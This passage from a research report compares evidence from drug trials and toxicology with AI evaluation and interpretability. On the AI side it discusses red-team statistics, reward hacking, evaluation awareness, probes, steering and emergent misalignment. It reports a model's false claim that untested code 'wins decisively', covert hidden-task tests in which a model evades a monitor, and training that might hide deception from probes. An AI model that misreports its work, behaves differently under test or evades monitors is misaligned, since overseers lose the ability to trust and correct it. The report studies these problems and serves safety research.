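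Ito and colleagues (2007) fed DEHP for 22 months to mice that lacked the receptor PPARα. About 26% of those on the higher dose developed liver tumours, compared with 10% of normal mice on the same dose. In the same year, Yang and colleagues reported that mice with PPARα permanently switched on in their liver cells didn't develop liver tumours, although the cells multiplied and made more peroxisomes. DEHP could therefore cause tumours without the receptor, and activating the receptor in liver cells didn't seem to be enough to cause them.

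An IARC working group returned DEHP to Group 2B in February 2011, and IARC's *Di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate* (2013) contains the full assessment. According to the review *Mechanistic considerations for human relevance of cancer hazard of di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate*, there is sufficient evidence that DEHP causes liver cancer in rats and mice, but little evidence on whether it causes cancer in people.

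Ito's experiment doesn't prove that DEHP causes cancer in people. It used few animals, and removing a receptor changes the liver in other ways, so the tumours might have arisen by a route that doesn't exist in normal mice. But the case for Group 3 depended on PPARα being the only route that mattered, and after 2007 nobody could be confident of that. With d-limonene, researchers had tested the chemical itself in animals without the protein before IARC made its decision.

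### Do assessors agree with each other?

The evidence that GRADE helps raters agree is fairly encouraging. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) had members of the GRADE group and students rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. Agreement between pairs of raters was about 0.3 when they used their own judgement and about 0.7 when they used GRADE, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they were rating clinical studies, which resemble each other much more than experiments on receptors, cells and mice do. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of EBM+. Parkkinen and colleagues (2018) described their tools as beta versions that their own team had tried out.

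Experts can disagree about a mechanism even when they follow the same steps. Corton and colleagues (2014) describe a panel that applied the mode-of-action framework to PPARα. Most members concluded that the route from PPARα to liver cancer was not relevant to people, while the rest thought it was unlikely to be. They agreed that people respond much less than rodents, and differed mainly over how well anyone understood why.

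An assessment can depend more on the grading scheme than on who applies it. In January 2025 the EPA concluded that DINP, a common replacement for older plastic softeners, was not likely to cause cancer in people at doses too low to activate PPARα. In June 2026 IARC put the same chemical in Group 2B, partly because of strong evidence that it acts on receptors, one of the ten key characteristics. Under the current Preamble, strong evidence of a key characteristic normally prevents assessors from dismissing animal tumours as irrelevant to people. So activating a receptor, which counted in DEHP's favour in 2000, can now count against a chemical. The two conclusions about DINP are compatible, because IARC asks whether a substance could cause cancer at any dose, and the EPA was asking about doses below a threshold.

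## How far does the comparison between medicine and AI hold?

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from the medical debate. Some argue that people can trust a well-tested AI system they can't explain, since some drugs worked for decades before anyone could explain them. Others think researchers should study AI models much as biologists study organisms, because tests can't cover every input a model may receive.

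### London's case for unexplained AI

London, the philosopher who used aspirin to defend opaque AI, was writing in 2019 about programs that help doctors diagnose disease or predict risk. He argued that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain, and that trusting explanations has harmed patients. For a long time, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they thought taking more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed it didn't. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two programs because nobody can explain it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis they could have avoided.

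*Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's similar remark that "we already accept black boxes in medicine". *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) largely accepts the argument when only health outcomes matter, but objects that patients also want answers about their treatment.

London discusses a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. The data were accurate, but these patients survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so using the program to decide who needed care would have endangered them. London concludes that users must know what question the data can answer. But researchers noticed the problem by reading the rules of a simpler model they had trained on the same data, so looking inside a model also helped.

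London would allow a system only for tasks on which people have checked its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. This rule suits a program that reads eye scans better than a general-purpose language model, which it suits badly because users bring it tasks that nobody listed in advance. London doesn't discuss such models, but many of their uses would count as untested by this standard.

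### An analogy that suggests methods

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, ask what kind of argument London's comparison supports. The simplest version goes like this:

1. What researchers know about drugs consists largely of associations, owes little to theory and leaves the drugs' inner workings obscure.
2. Randomised trials can still show which drugs to rely on.
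3. AI systems have the same three features.
4. Something like a randomised trial can therefore show which AI systems to rely on.

Ratti and Zuchowski reject the last step as a prediction, because the three features don't imply that trials work. Researchers learned from experience that trials can work despite them in medicine, and they would have to learn the same about AI.

Ratti and Zuchowski call the analogy "generative", meaning that it suggests a research strategy worth trying. After Watson and Crick described DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow treated the link between DNA and proteins as a code to break, with four letters in DNA and twenty in proteins. This led to fruitful research, while Lord Kelvin's idea of treating atoms as vortices did not. An analogy of this kind can only be judged by its results, and Ratti and Zuchowski note that failed ones are rarely recorded in the literature.

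The strategy they take from medicine is reliabilist: people can trust a result because the process behind it usually gets things right, even if they can't explain the result. Turning a molecule into a treatment produces information as well as a drug, including the right dose, the timing and the patients who benefit. The process is reliable if it usually keeps the combinations that work and drops those that don't. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish two things it should deliver:

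- **Ensemble-reliability.** The treatment works under the conditions in which researchers developed it.
- **Use-reliability.** Doctors have enough information to judge whether it will work somewhere new.

Ratti and Zuchowski want AI developers to document the conditions a system was built for, its intended use, and its performance, including in subgroups. Some programs that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned to recognise how patients were positioned. More varied data, and better records of where the data came from, might have prevented this. They conclude that transparency is redundant, because developers can manage the risks of an opaque system without making it less opaque.

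This is more convincing for ensemble-reliability than for use-reliability. To judge whether a new hospital is similar enough, someone has to know which differences matter, which brings back the extrapolator's circle. Doctors could have read the ages of the patients in the benoxaprofen trials, but to see that age mattered, they also needed to know that frail old people clear the drug slowly. Ratti and Zuchowski do recommend tools that show when a program relies on irrelevant parts of an image, but they doubt that such tools can show that it works. Pérez-González and Iranzo similarly trust mechanisms in medicine more as grounds for doubting an extrapolation than for justifying one.

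### What randomised trials of AI measure

Researchers have already tested AI in trials like those used in medicine. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, an earlier draft of Ratti and Zuchowski's argument, describes a breast-screening trial of 80,033 women. Researchers randomly assigned each woman's scan to either two human readers or one reader with an AI system. Cancer detection rates were similar in both groups, and staff in the AI group had much less work.

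*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for a related kind of trial, in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance on a task with a control group's. The guidelines include keeping the model's version constant, checking whether people in the control group are using AI on their own, and requiring stronger statistical evidence than usual for new claims. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

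A trial like this measures how access to AI affects particular people doing a particular task. It doesn't show how the model will respond to inputs that nobody tried. The guidelines call mechanistic understanding "essential for generalizing" to other tools, tasks and people, but there the term refers to understanding how people use the tool, which researchers can learn from interviews and chat logs. Proponents of trials in both medicine and AI turn to mechanisms when they want to extrapolate.

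Developers can also test a random sample of real requests. Medical researchers can rarely sample patients this way, so for common requests AI developers may have a better basis for generalising than most drug trials provide. But the sample may contain no examples of a rare failure, and people may use the model differently later.

### The case for understanding mechanisms

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that testing can't be enough where mistakes are dangerous. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers also need to know how its parts work together. They would then have some basis for predicting its behaviour in new situations.

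Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary testing would not have revealed this. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example shows that knowing a mechanism can expose a danger, but a claim of safety would require ruling out every other danger, and the example doesn't show that researchers could have done that.

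### Are networks too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that attempts to explain AI models through their internal mechanisms will probably fail. Advanced models take up terabytes, and nobody is likely to compress one into an explanation that a person can understand. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where much of the risk lies. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should study larger patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule. They also say that a decade of work on individual neurons and circuits had produced almost nothing of practical use by May 2025.

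Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't need to explain every number in a model, because the same patterns recur many times and a fairly abstract description is often enough. The weather example partly supports them, since forecasters do use a mechanism, the physics of moving air, at a scale they can handle. Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept internal evidence. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, in which researchers read and alter patterns of activity spread across many neurons. So the two sides disagree mainly about the level at which to study a model.

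The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A partial explanation can show that a model has a particular flaw, as with CLIP, but to show that a model has no dangerous flaw, researchers would have to account for the parts the explanation leaves out.

### Comparing the two fields point by point

The table lists the main differences and how each affects a lesson from medicine. The descriptions of AI below draw largely on published work, but the links to particular medical lessons are mostly this report's own inferences. The main exceptions are the comparisons with drug trials and surrogate endpoints, which others have also made.

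| Feature of AI | Lesson from medicine | How well the lesson applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read every weight and alter any part exactly | Unknown pathways spoil predictions | Less well, but it still applies |
| Runs repeat and copies are identical | Patients differ, and nobody sees both outcomes for one patient | Much less well |
| Separately trained models have no common ancestor | Related species often share mechanisms | Less well |
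| Models change often | Long experience can make up for a missing explanation | Less well |
| Attackers can choose the inputs | A good average can hide a group that does badly | Even better |
| Failures may be rare and severe | Showing safety is harder than showing danger | Even better |
| Training can act on the measure | Surrogate endpoints mislead | Even better |
| A model may behave differently in tests | A comparison group cancels out the effects of being studied | Less well, because many tests have no such group |

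### Where AI is easier to study

Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about understanding AI than about understanding brains. Developers have a complete record of a model's weights, and they can change any part of the model and observe the effects. No doctor has that kind of access to a patient. Outside researchers often don't have it to a model either, because many companies keep the weights private.

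An ordinary medical trial can't show a treatment's effect on any one patient, but AI researchers can run a model twice on the same input, once with a component switched off, and see both outcomes. Models often choose their words partly at random, but developers can control for that. They can also replay a copy's strange response, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's unexplained reaction to a sedative. Because the copies are identical, researchers don't have to account for differences between individuals. But every copy also has the same flaws, so one mistake can occur everywhere at once.

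Even exact experiments can mislead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing when scientists suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Feedback makes drugs' effects hard to predict in much the same way. A component of a model may therefore matter even though removing it changes little, and a large change may partly reflect how the rest of the network reacts.

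Easy access to a model's internals also makes the extrapolator's circle harder to avoid in one respect. A short study of blood levels in elderly people is useful because researchers can do it without waiting to see how long those people live. But researchers have to run a model to see how it computes its response to a new input, and that normally gives them the output as well. For a single input, internal evidence is therefore redundant unless people can't tell whether the output is good or need a warning before the model acts. Internal evidence would be most valuable if it supported a conclusion about a class of untested inputs.

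### Similarity without common descent

In Steel's method, researchers can reasonably assume that some stages match in rats and humans, because both inherited much of their chemistry from a common ancestor. Two AI models trained separately have no common ancestor, although developers often make new versions by further training an old model.

Kästner and Crook also argue that models will be similar because systems that perform the same difficult tasks efficiently tend to arrive at similar solutions, and because developers increasingly use similar designs. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's way of solving a task stayed fairly stable during training and across model sizes, even though different components carried it out. These findings give some support to general claims about models, but a tool that monitors one particular component may stop working in the next version. Different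 models may also do the same task in different ways, just as rats, pigs and people all get rid of phenol by different routes.

London's comparison with aspirin is weakened by how often AI models change. Doctors had a century's experience with the same molecule, whereas developers may replace a model within months. A new version is a little like a biosimilar, but makers of biosimilars have to show that the copy closely matches the original, while developers usually change a model to make it behave differently.

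### Attackers and rare failures

Drug trials can miss patients for whom a drug is dangerous, but people rarely seek out those patients to harm them, whereas people do search for inputs that make AI models fail. Suppose one in 10,000 ways of phrasing a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards. Someone who tries 10,000 phrasings at random has a 63% chance of success, and someone who learns from each failure may need far fewer. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula weights each group's result by the group's share of the target population. An attacker can choose only inputs from the worst group, so the weighted average may be irrelevant.

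Tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities: a model produces harmful output at a rate $p$, or at half that rate. If $n$ independent tests produce no harmful output, the odds that the model has the higher rate are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

The table shows how this works for 520 tests, the size of one widely used set of harmful prompts, if someone initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

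| Higher harm rate, $p$ | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |

The tests provide useful evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Even 100,000 tests with no harm found couldn't halve the odds if the higher rate were below about one in 72,000. Kaur compares this with drug trials, which support safety claims only in proportion to their power to detect harm.

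Better-aimed tests can provide much stronger evidence. Kaur gives the example of a team of testers who would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails to break the model, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. It would take about 4,400 clean tests to lower the odds that much when the higher rate is one in 1,000. Knowing a model's mechanisms could help testers decide what to test, much as knowledge of the body helps companies choose which drugs to test. Mechanistic evidence is needed more for the rarest failures, because there may be no adequate test for them. But that doesn't make the evidence more reliable, and in medicine mechanisms have been a poor basis for claims that nothing will go wrong.

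### When training or testing changes the result

Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, although nobody had designed it by trying millions of small changes and keeping those that raised the reading. Developers train AI models in roughly that way, which can make a good score even less reliable as evidence. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses medical AI whose scores feed back into its training, and cites evidence of reward hacking, in which models learn to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. It argues that independent clinical evidence should decide whether an updated model reaches patients. Measurements of a model's internals have the same problem. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, they may have hidden the deception from the probe without removing it.

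A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.7, which found that in about 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. The true rate could be higher, because a model doesn't always say when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

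It is unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered the activations of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make it less likely to mention being in a test. In some cases, it then misbehaved more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed such remarks in other models' reasoning and found at most small effects on their answers. Knecht and colleagues' results concern only what models write, so they don't rule out an effect of recognition that a model never puts into words.

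Patients in a drug trial also know that researchers are studying them, but in a blinded trial this affects both groups alike, so the comparison is still fair. Developers often want to measure how frequently a single model misbehaves, and they have no second group to cancel the effect of the test. Anthropic's experiment is a rough substitute for blinding, but changing a model's activations may affect more than its recognition of the test. Researchers would have to rule that out before using the altered model's behaviour to predict how the original behaves in ordinary use.

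## How well do findings inside AI models predict behaviour on new inputs?

Internal evidence is most useful to a developer when findings from one set of inputs predict what the model will do on another. Since 2025, several research teams have tested how well such predictions hold. They found failures that closely resemble some in medicine, and a few successes. The AI studies seldom mention drugs or patients, so the comparisons with medicine here are mostly inferences from reading both literatures.

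### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a model's internals into three levels taken from Pearl's work on causation. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | What researchers find | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at one layer differ between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers | Researchers can read refusal from that layer | That layer computes refusal |
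| Intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked for that prompt | It would work for other prompts |

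Even the counterfactual claim is about a prompt that researchers have already examined. To extend any of these findings to untested prompts, they need a further assumption about what those prompts have in common with the examined ones. Extending a medical trial's result to patients outside the trial takes the same kind of assumption.

Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are very hard to establish, even though AI researchers can run the same prompt twice. Their reasons are that researchers have to specify what they are holding fixed, and that changing one part of a model usually changes the parts after it.

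A pilot study compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims used wording that readers could take to mean more than the method supports, such as saying that a layer "encodes" a concept when a probe had only detected it. The study attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and does not claim that the findings are wrong. It inferred the strength of each claim largely from its verbs, which is a matter of judgement, so the figure measures how often papers use ambiguous wording.

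### How many experiments a claim needs

Researchers can't try every prompt, so even an intervention claim rests on a sample. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how large that sample has to be. Many of their claims are about attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. A typical one is that some set of at most three heads carries the answer to a type of question. To test it, researchers run the model on two prompts with different answers, copy those heads' outputs from the second run into the first, and check whether the model now prefers the second answer. The claim holds if this works more than, say, 90% of the time.

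To be sure of confirming a true claim, while accepting a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, researchers need on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

experiments. $D^*$ is the information that an average experiment provides for telling the real mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $D^*$ is 0.01, they need at least 300. If $D^*$ is zero, no number is enough. When the best set of heads succeeds only slightly more often than the threshold requires, $D^*$ shrinks with the square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive to confirm.

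Before running their experiments, he and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models and predicted the resources needed to test each one. They confirmed 220 claims, and 89% of those took about as much as predicted. They also confirmed in five models that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations. The usual practice of estimating a success rate from one batch of prompts did much worse. With 100 prompts, it accepted false claims 38% of the time when they were off by half a percentage point.

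Models with equally good scores can work differently. Thirty small networks trained on the same task all reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two internal units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Three language models from one family all recalled capital cities almost perfectly, but the middle-sized one needed two attention heads, while the smaller and larger ones needed three.

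He and colleagues compare registering a claim in advance with registering a clinical trial. As in a trial, the guarantee covers only the population that the researchers sampled, in this case a population of prompts. Many of these prompts were variations on one sentence pattern, so confirming a claim about them does not establish whether it holds in a conversation with a user.

### Do two models share a mechanism?

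A developer who has found a mechanism in one model would like to know whether to expect it in the next. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows from the way neuroscientists compare cell types and lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- They perform the same function.
- They appear at the same stage of training.
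- They sit in similar positions.
- They connect to other components in similar ways.
- They occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

Trott tested the second and third on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test used Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In all 36 models, these heads emerged after about a thousand training steps, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the heads' development. Their positions were much less consistent. Even in the smallest model, some versions had them in the third layer and others in the fourth.

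So someone studying a new Pythia model would know roughly when to look for these heads but would have to search for them again. Trott chose an easy case, a simple kind of head in nearly identical models, because findings should carry over here if they carry over anywhere. The study also measured only what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. This is closer to comparing mice from one inbred strain than to comparing mice with people, and it gives little reason to expect the same pattern in another company's model.

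### Components that compensate

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, correctly predicts "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much of that prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as would be expected from the separate effects. A researcher who removed only the three main heads might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

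Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that does nothing in the normal model can look identical to an irrelevant component in any test of one component at a time. They therefore remove the three main heads first, then test each of the other 141 to see which have become more important. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that leaves the main heads in place, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. It works only if researchers already know which heads to remove first. Otherwise, they would have to search nearly 500,000 possible sets of three.

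Do the backups switch on when the main heads fail? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are usually active all along. They studied four larger models judging whether statements were true, and instead of simply deleting the main signal they turned it down in steps. Let $\lambda$ be the signal's strength, with 1 as normal, 0 as absent and −1 as reversed. A component's support for the right answer was close to a straight line:

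$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

If $a$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, the component opposes the right answer in the normal model ($E = -2$) and supports it once the signal has gone ($E = 1$). The component was a counterweight whose opposition disappeared with the signal, so nothing new has switched on. Of 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, but the pattern did not hold when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the signal past full reversal.

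Cancer researchers similarly disagreed over whether vemurafenib activates EGFR in bowel cancer or only releases a signal that was already there. The parallel is looser for prediction. A tumour can change over hours or months, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during a test and any compensation happens within a single run. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of a component's response from the weights alone, but nobody can predict a patient's compensation from a medical chart in that way.

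### Steering that goes the wrong way

Some drugs worsen the condition they normally treat, and steering a model can likewise make the intended behaviour less likely. To steer a model towards honesty, for example, researchers average its activations on honest answers, subtract the average on dishonest ones, and add the difference, called a steering vector, to its activations as it runs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using multiple-choice questions. On average, steering made the intended answers more likely. But on about a third of the questions it made them less likely, and for individual behaviours this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

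Reversals on this scale are far more common than most paradoxical drug reactions, and in principle less mysterious. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether an unexplained reaction always has a hidden cause. But Braun and colleagues measured the scores that a model computes for each answer before any random choice of words, so the same question should produce a reversal every time, for some reason in the weights.

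Braun and colleagues could predict which behaviours would be hard to steer, because the activation differences for those behaviours pointed in inconsistent directions. This helps identify vectors that may be unreliable, but it doesn't let anyone predict which particular questions will reverse. They also studied only one fairly old model.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that detect a concept very well but suppress it on most inputs when added to the activations. They found these vectors in three newer models and across five concepts. In the closest medical case, smokers' blood levels of beta-carotene suggested a benefit, but beta-carotene pills did harm. The causes may differ, though, and Torop and colleagues can't yet fully explain their vectors.

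When the researchers steered with an inverted vector, later heads responded as if the concept were absent. The researchers could use this internal evidence to identify inverted vectors without generating any text, then reverse their sign. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe's reading is used as a proxy for something harder to check, such as whether a request is malicious. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. On data from other sources, accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the data. The probes seem to have learned superficial patterns that correlated with harmful requests in the training data.

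The parallel with surrogate endpoints is loose. Surrogates usually fail when a drug changes the surrogate without changing the outcome, but with these probes the model stayed the same and only the inputs changed. The programs that diagnosed COVID-19 from the patient's position in an X-ray are a closer match.

### Predicting mistakes from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether probes fail because they read the wrong things. If researchers know which internal variable a model uses to get an answer, that variable may be a better guide on new inputs than whatever happened to correlate with success on old ones. They tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with five tasks. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price falls within a given range. The method has three steps:

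1. Find where the model stores the key variable, such as whether the price is above the lower limit, by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the answer changes as it should.
2. Run the model on a new input and copy that variable's value into runs on old inputs that the model got right.
3. If those runs now give the answers that the value implies, predict that the model has answered the new input correctly.

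They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with another currency symbol. The table uses the same scale as before, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), and shows the best version of each method.

| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
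| Completing a sentence with the right name, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| General-knowledge exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On the price task, the probe scored 0.96 before the currency changed and the mechanism scored 0.91, so anyone choosing between them by their results on familiar inputs would have picked the probe, which failed after the change. The mechanism did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Its advantage was smaller where they only partly understood how the model does the task, as in the exam. In the last row, the difference is within the margin of error.

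Huang and colleagues know that the model is usually right when it uses a certain mechanism, and they check whether it is using that mechanism on a new input. Doctors similarly give a stroke patient a CT scan before aspirin to check that the stroke wasn't caused by bleeding.

The method requires running the model on each new input, so it can't show in advance that a whole class of inputs is safe. But it doesn't need anyone to mark the model's answers, which is an advantage where marking is slow or expensive. All the changes left the task itself intact, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a request unlike any of the five tasks.

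### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, came closer to a prediction made in advance. They measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a list of 67 behaviours, in three models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a side effect. The side effects weren't symmetrical. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

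Developers often check for side effects by measuring how similar two steering vectors are. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects. Because it is the same in both directions, it also can't explain why steering behaviour A affects behaviour B differently from how steering B affects A. Ong and colleagues instead used unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer spreads to later layers, then used probes at those layers to predict which behaviours it would affect. When their method flagged a side effect as large, its prediction of whether the behaviour would increase or decrease was correct 68–78% of the time.

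Ong and colleagues examined the later stages of the mechanism, as Steel did when comparing species. A forecast that is wrong in a quarter of cases is too unreliable to replace testing, but it would help a developer decide which of 67 behaviours to test first.

### How narrow training spread to broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model given further training on insecure code also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is hard to catch with behavioural evaluation, because someone checking the model's code would have little reason to ask it about other subjects.

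Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features, to compare the model's features before and after the extra training. Several features associated with badly behaved characters had changed. The one they call a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

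This is stronger evidence than a correlation, for the same reason that adding EGFR to melanoma cells was. Developers also want results like this, because one internal measurement helps predict answers on many subjects that the training didn't cover. But Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models they already knew had gone wrong, so it matters whether the result holds elsewhere.

Later work gives partial support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), four models trained on three harmful datasets gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. In all four, the training strengthened the same kinds of feature, including ones for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play. Like a basket trial, the study tested whether a shared internal change goes with the same result in different settings, and here it largely did.

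But the bad behaviour varies with the training data. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports on one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on six datasets. After some of them, the model produced harmful answers and described itself in ways that matched. After others, it produced harmful answers at high rates but described itself as an aligned AI system and rejected its own harmful outputs. A single "persona" is therefore too simple an explanation, much as a shared BRAF mutation was for how tumours would respond. A developer has good reason to test the model on unrelated subjects if the toxic persona feature becomes more active during training, but the model could still misbehave through some other mechanism if it doesn't.

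## What would a safety argument based on a model's internals have to show?

To reassure people about untested inputs, a developer has to argue from the tested inputs to the untested ones, much as a drug company has to argue from a drug's results in adults to its effects in children. A finding about a model's internals can be part of that argument but can't replace it. Recent documents from AI developers include a good deal of evidence about models' internals, but mainly to explain or catch bad behaviour.

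### How developers use internal evidence now

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and sorted the evidence into seven families. One family, mechanistic evidence, includes findings about how a model's internal features lead to its outputs. Lee and colleagues found it explicitly in six studies and inferred it in another four, while about 40 explicitly used tests of behaviour.

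They think mechanistic evidence is most useful for explaining why a model failed and for arguing that it can't or won't do something harmful, for example because training has made refusal part of how it works. Lee and colleagues class the second kind of argument as deductive, since a built-in property would prevent the harmful action. But a developer who has tested only some requests still has to extrapolate to conclude that refusal is built in for the rest.

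Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. It describes an analysis with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the model's activations at one token into a written description. A Claude model used these descriptions to look for places where the activations didn't match what the tested model had written.

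In one transcript, the tested model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively". The model could not run code, and the tool described the passage as an invented experiment. In another transcript, the model responded well to a user who had become dependent on it, but the tool described the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither the user nor the model had mentioned grading. Anthropic lists ten patterns of this kind and concludes that none of them indicates a significant misalignment concern.

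That conclusion applies to the transcripts examined and provides little evidence about untested inputs. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and the activations all came from an early snapshot of the model. Similarly, doctors who examine patients who have reacted badly to a drug can explain those reactions without learning who will react next.

One claim in Anthropic's wider argument about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company updated this claim using tests in which the model tries to complete a hidden harmful task without alerting a monitor. In one set, the model succeeded 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9% with it. Analysis of the model's internals contributes less directly, as part of the alignment assessment that supports other claims. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic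 harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made the company less certain.

Anthropic also uses internal evidence in everyday operation. A probe reads Fable 5.1's activations on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. A false alarm matters little because the second model reviews the flagged request, but a harmful request that the probe misses never gets that review.

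OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model's awareness of evaluations limits what those evaluations reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI has added monitoring for misalignment wherever outside users let the model use tools. It says that when it uses the model itself, it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning. That reasoning is part of the model's output, so it isn't evidence about the model's internals. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

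### Five ways to judge a claim about internals

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging claims about how a model works. The last column of the table gives the closest medical counterpart of each, a comparison they don't make.

| Dimension | Example of a test | Closest medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
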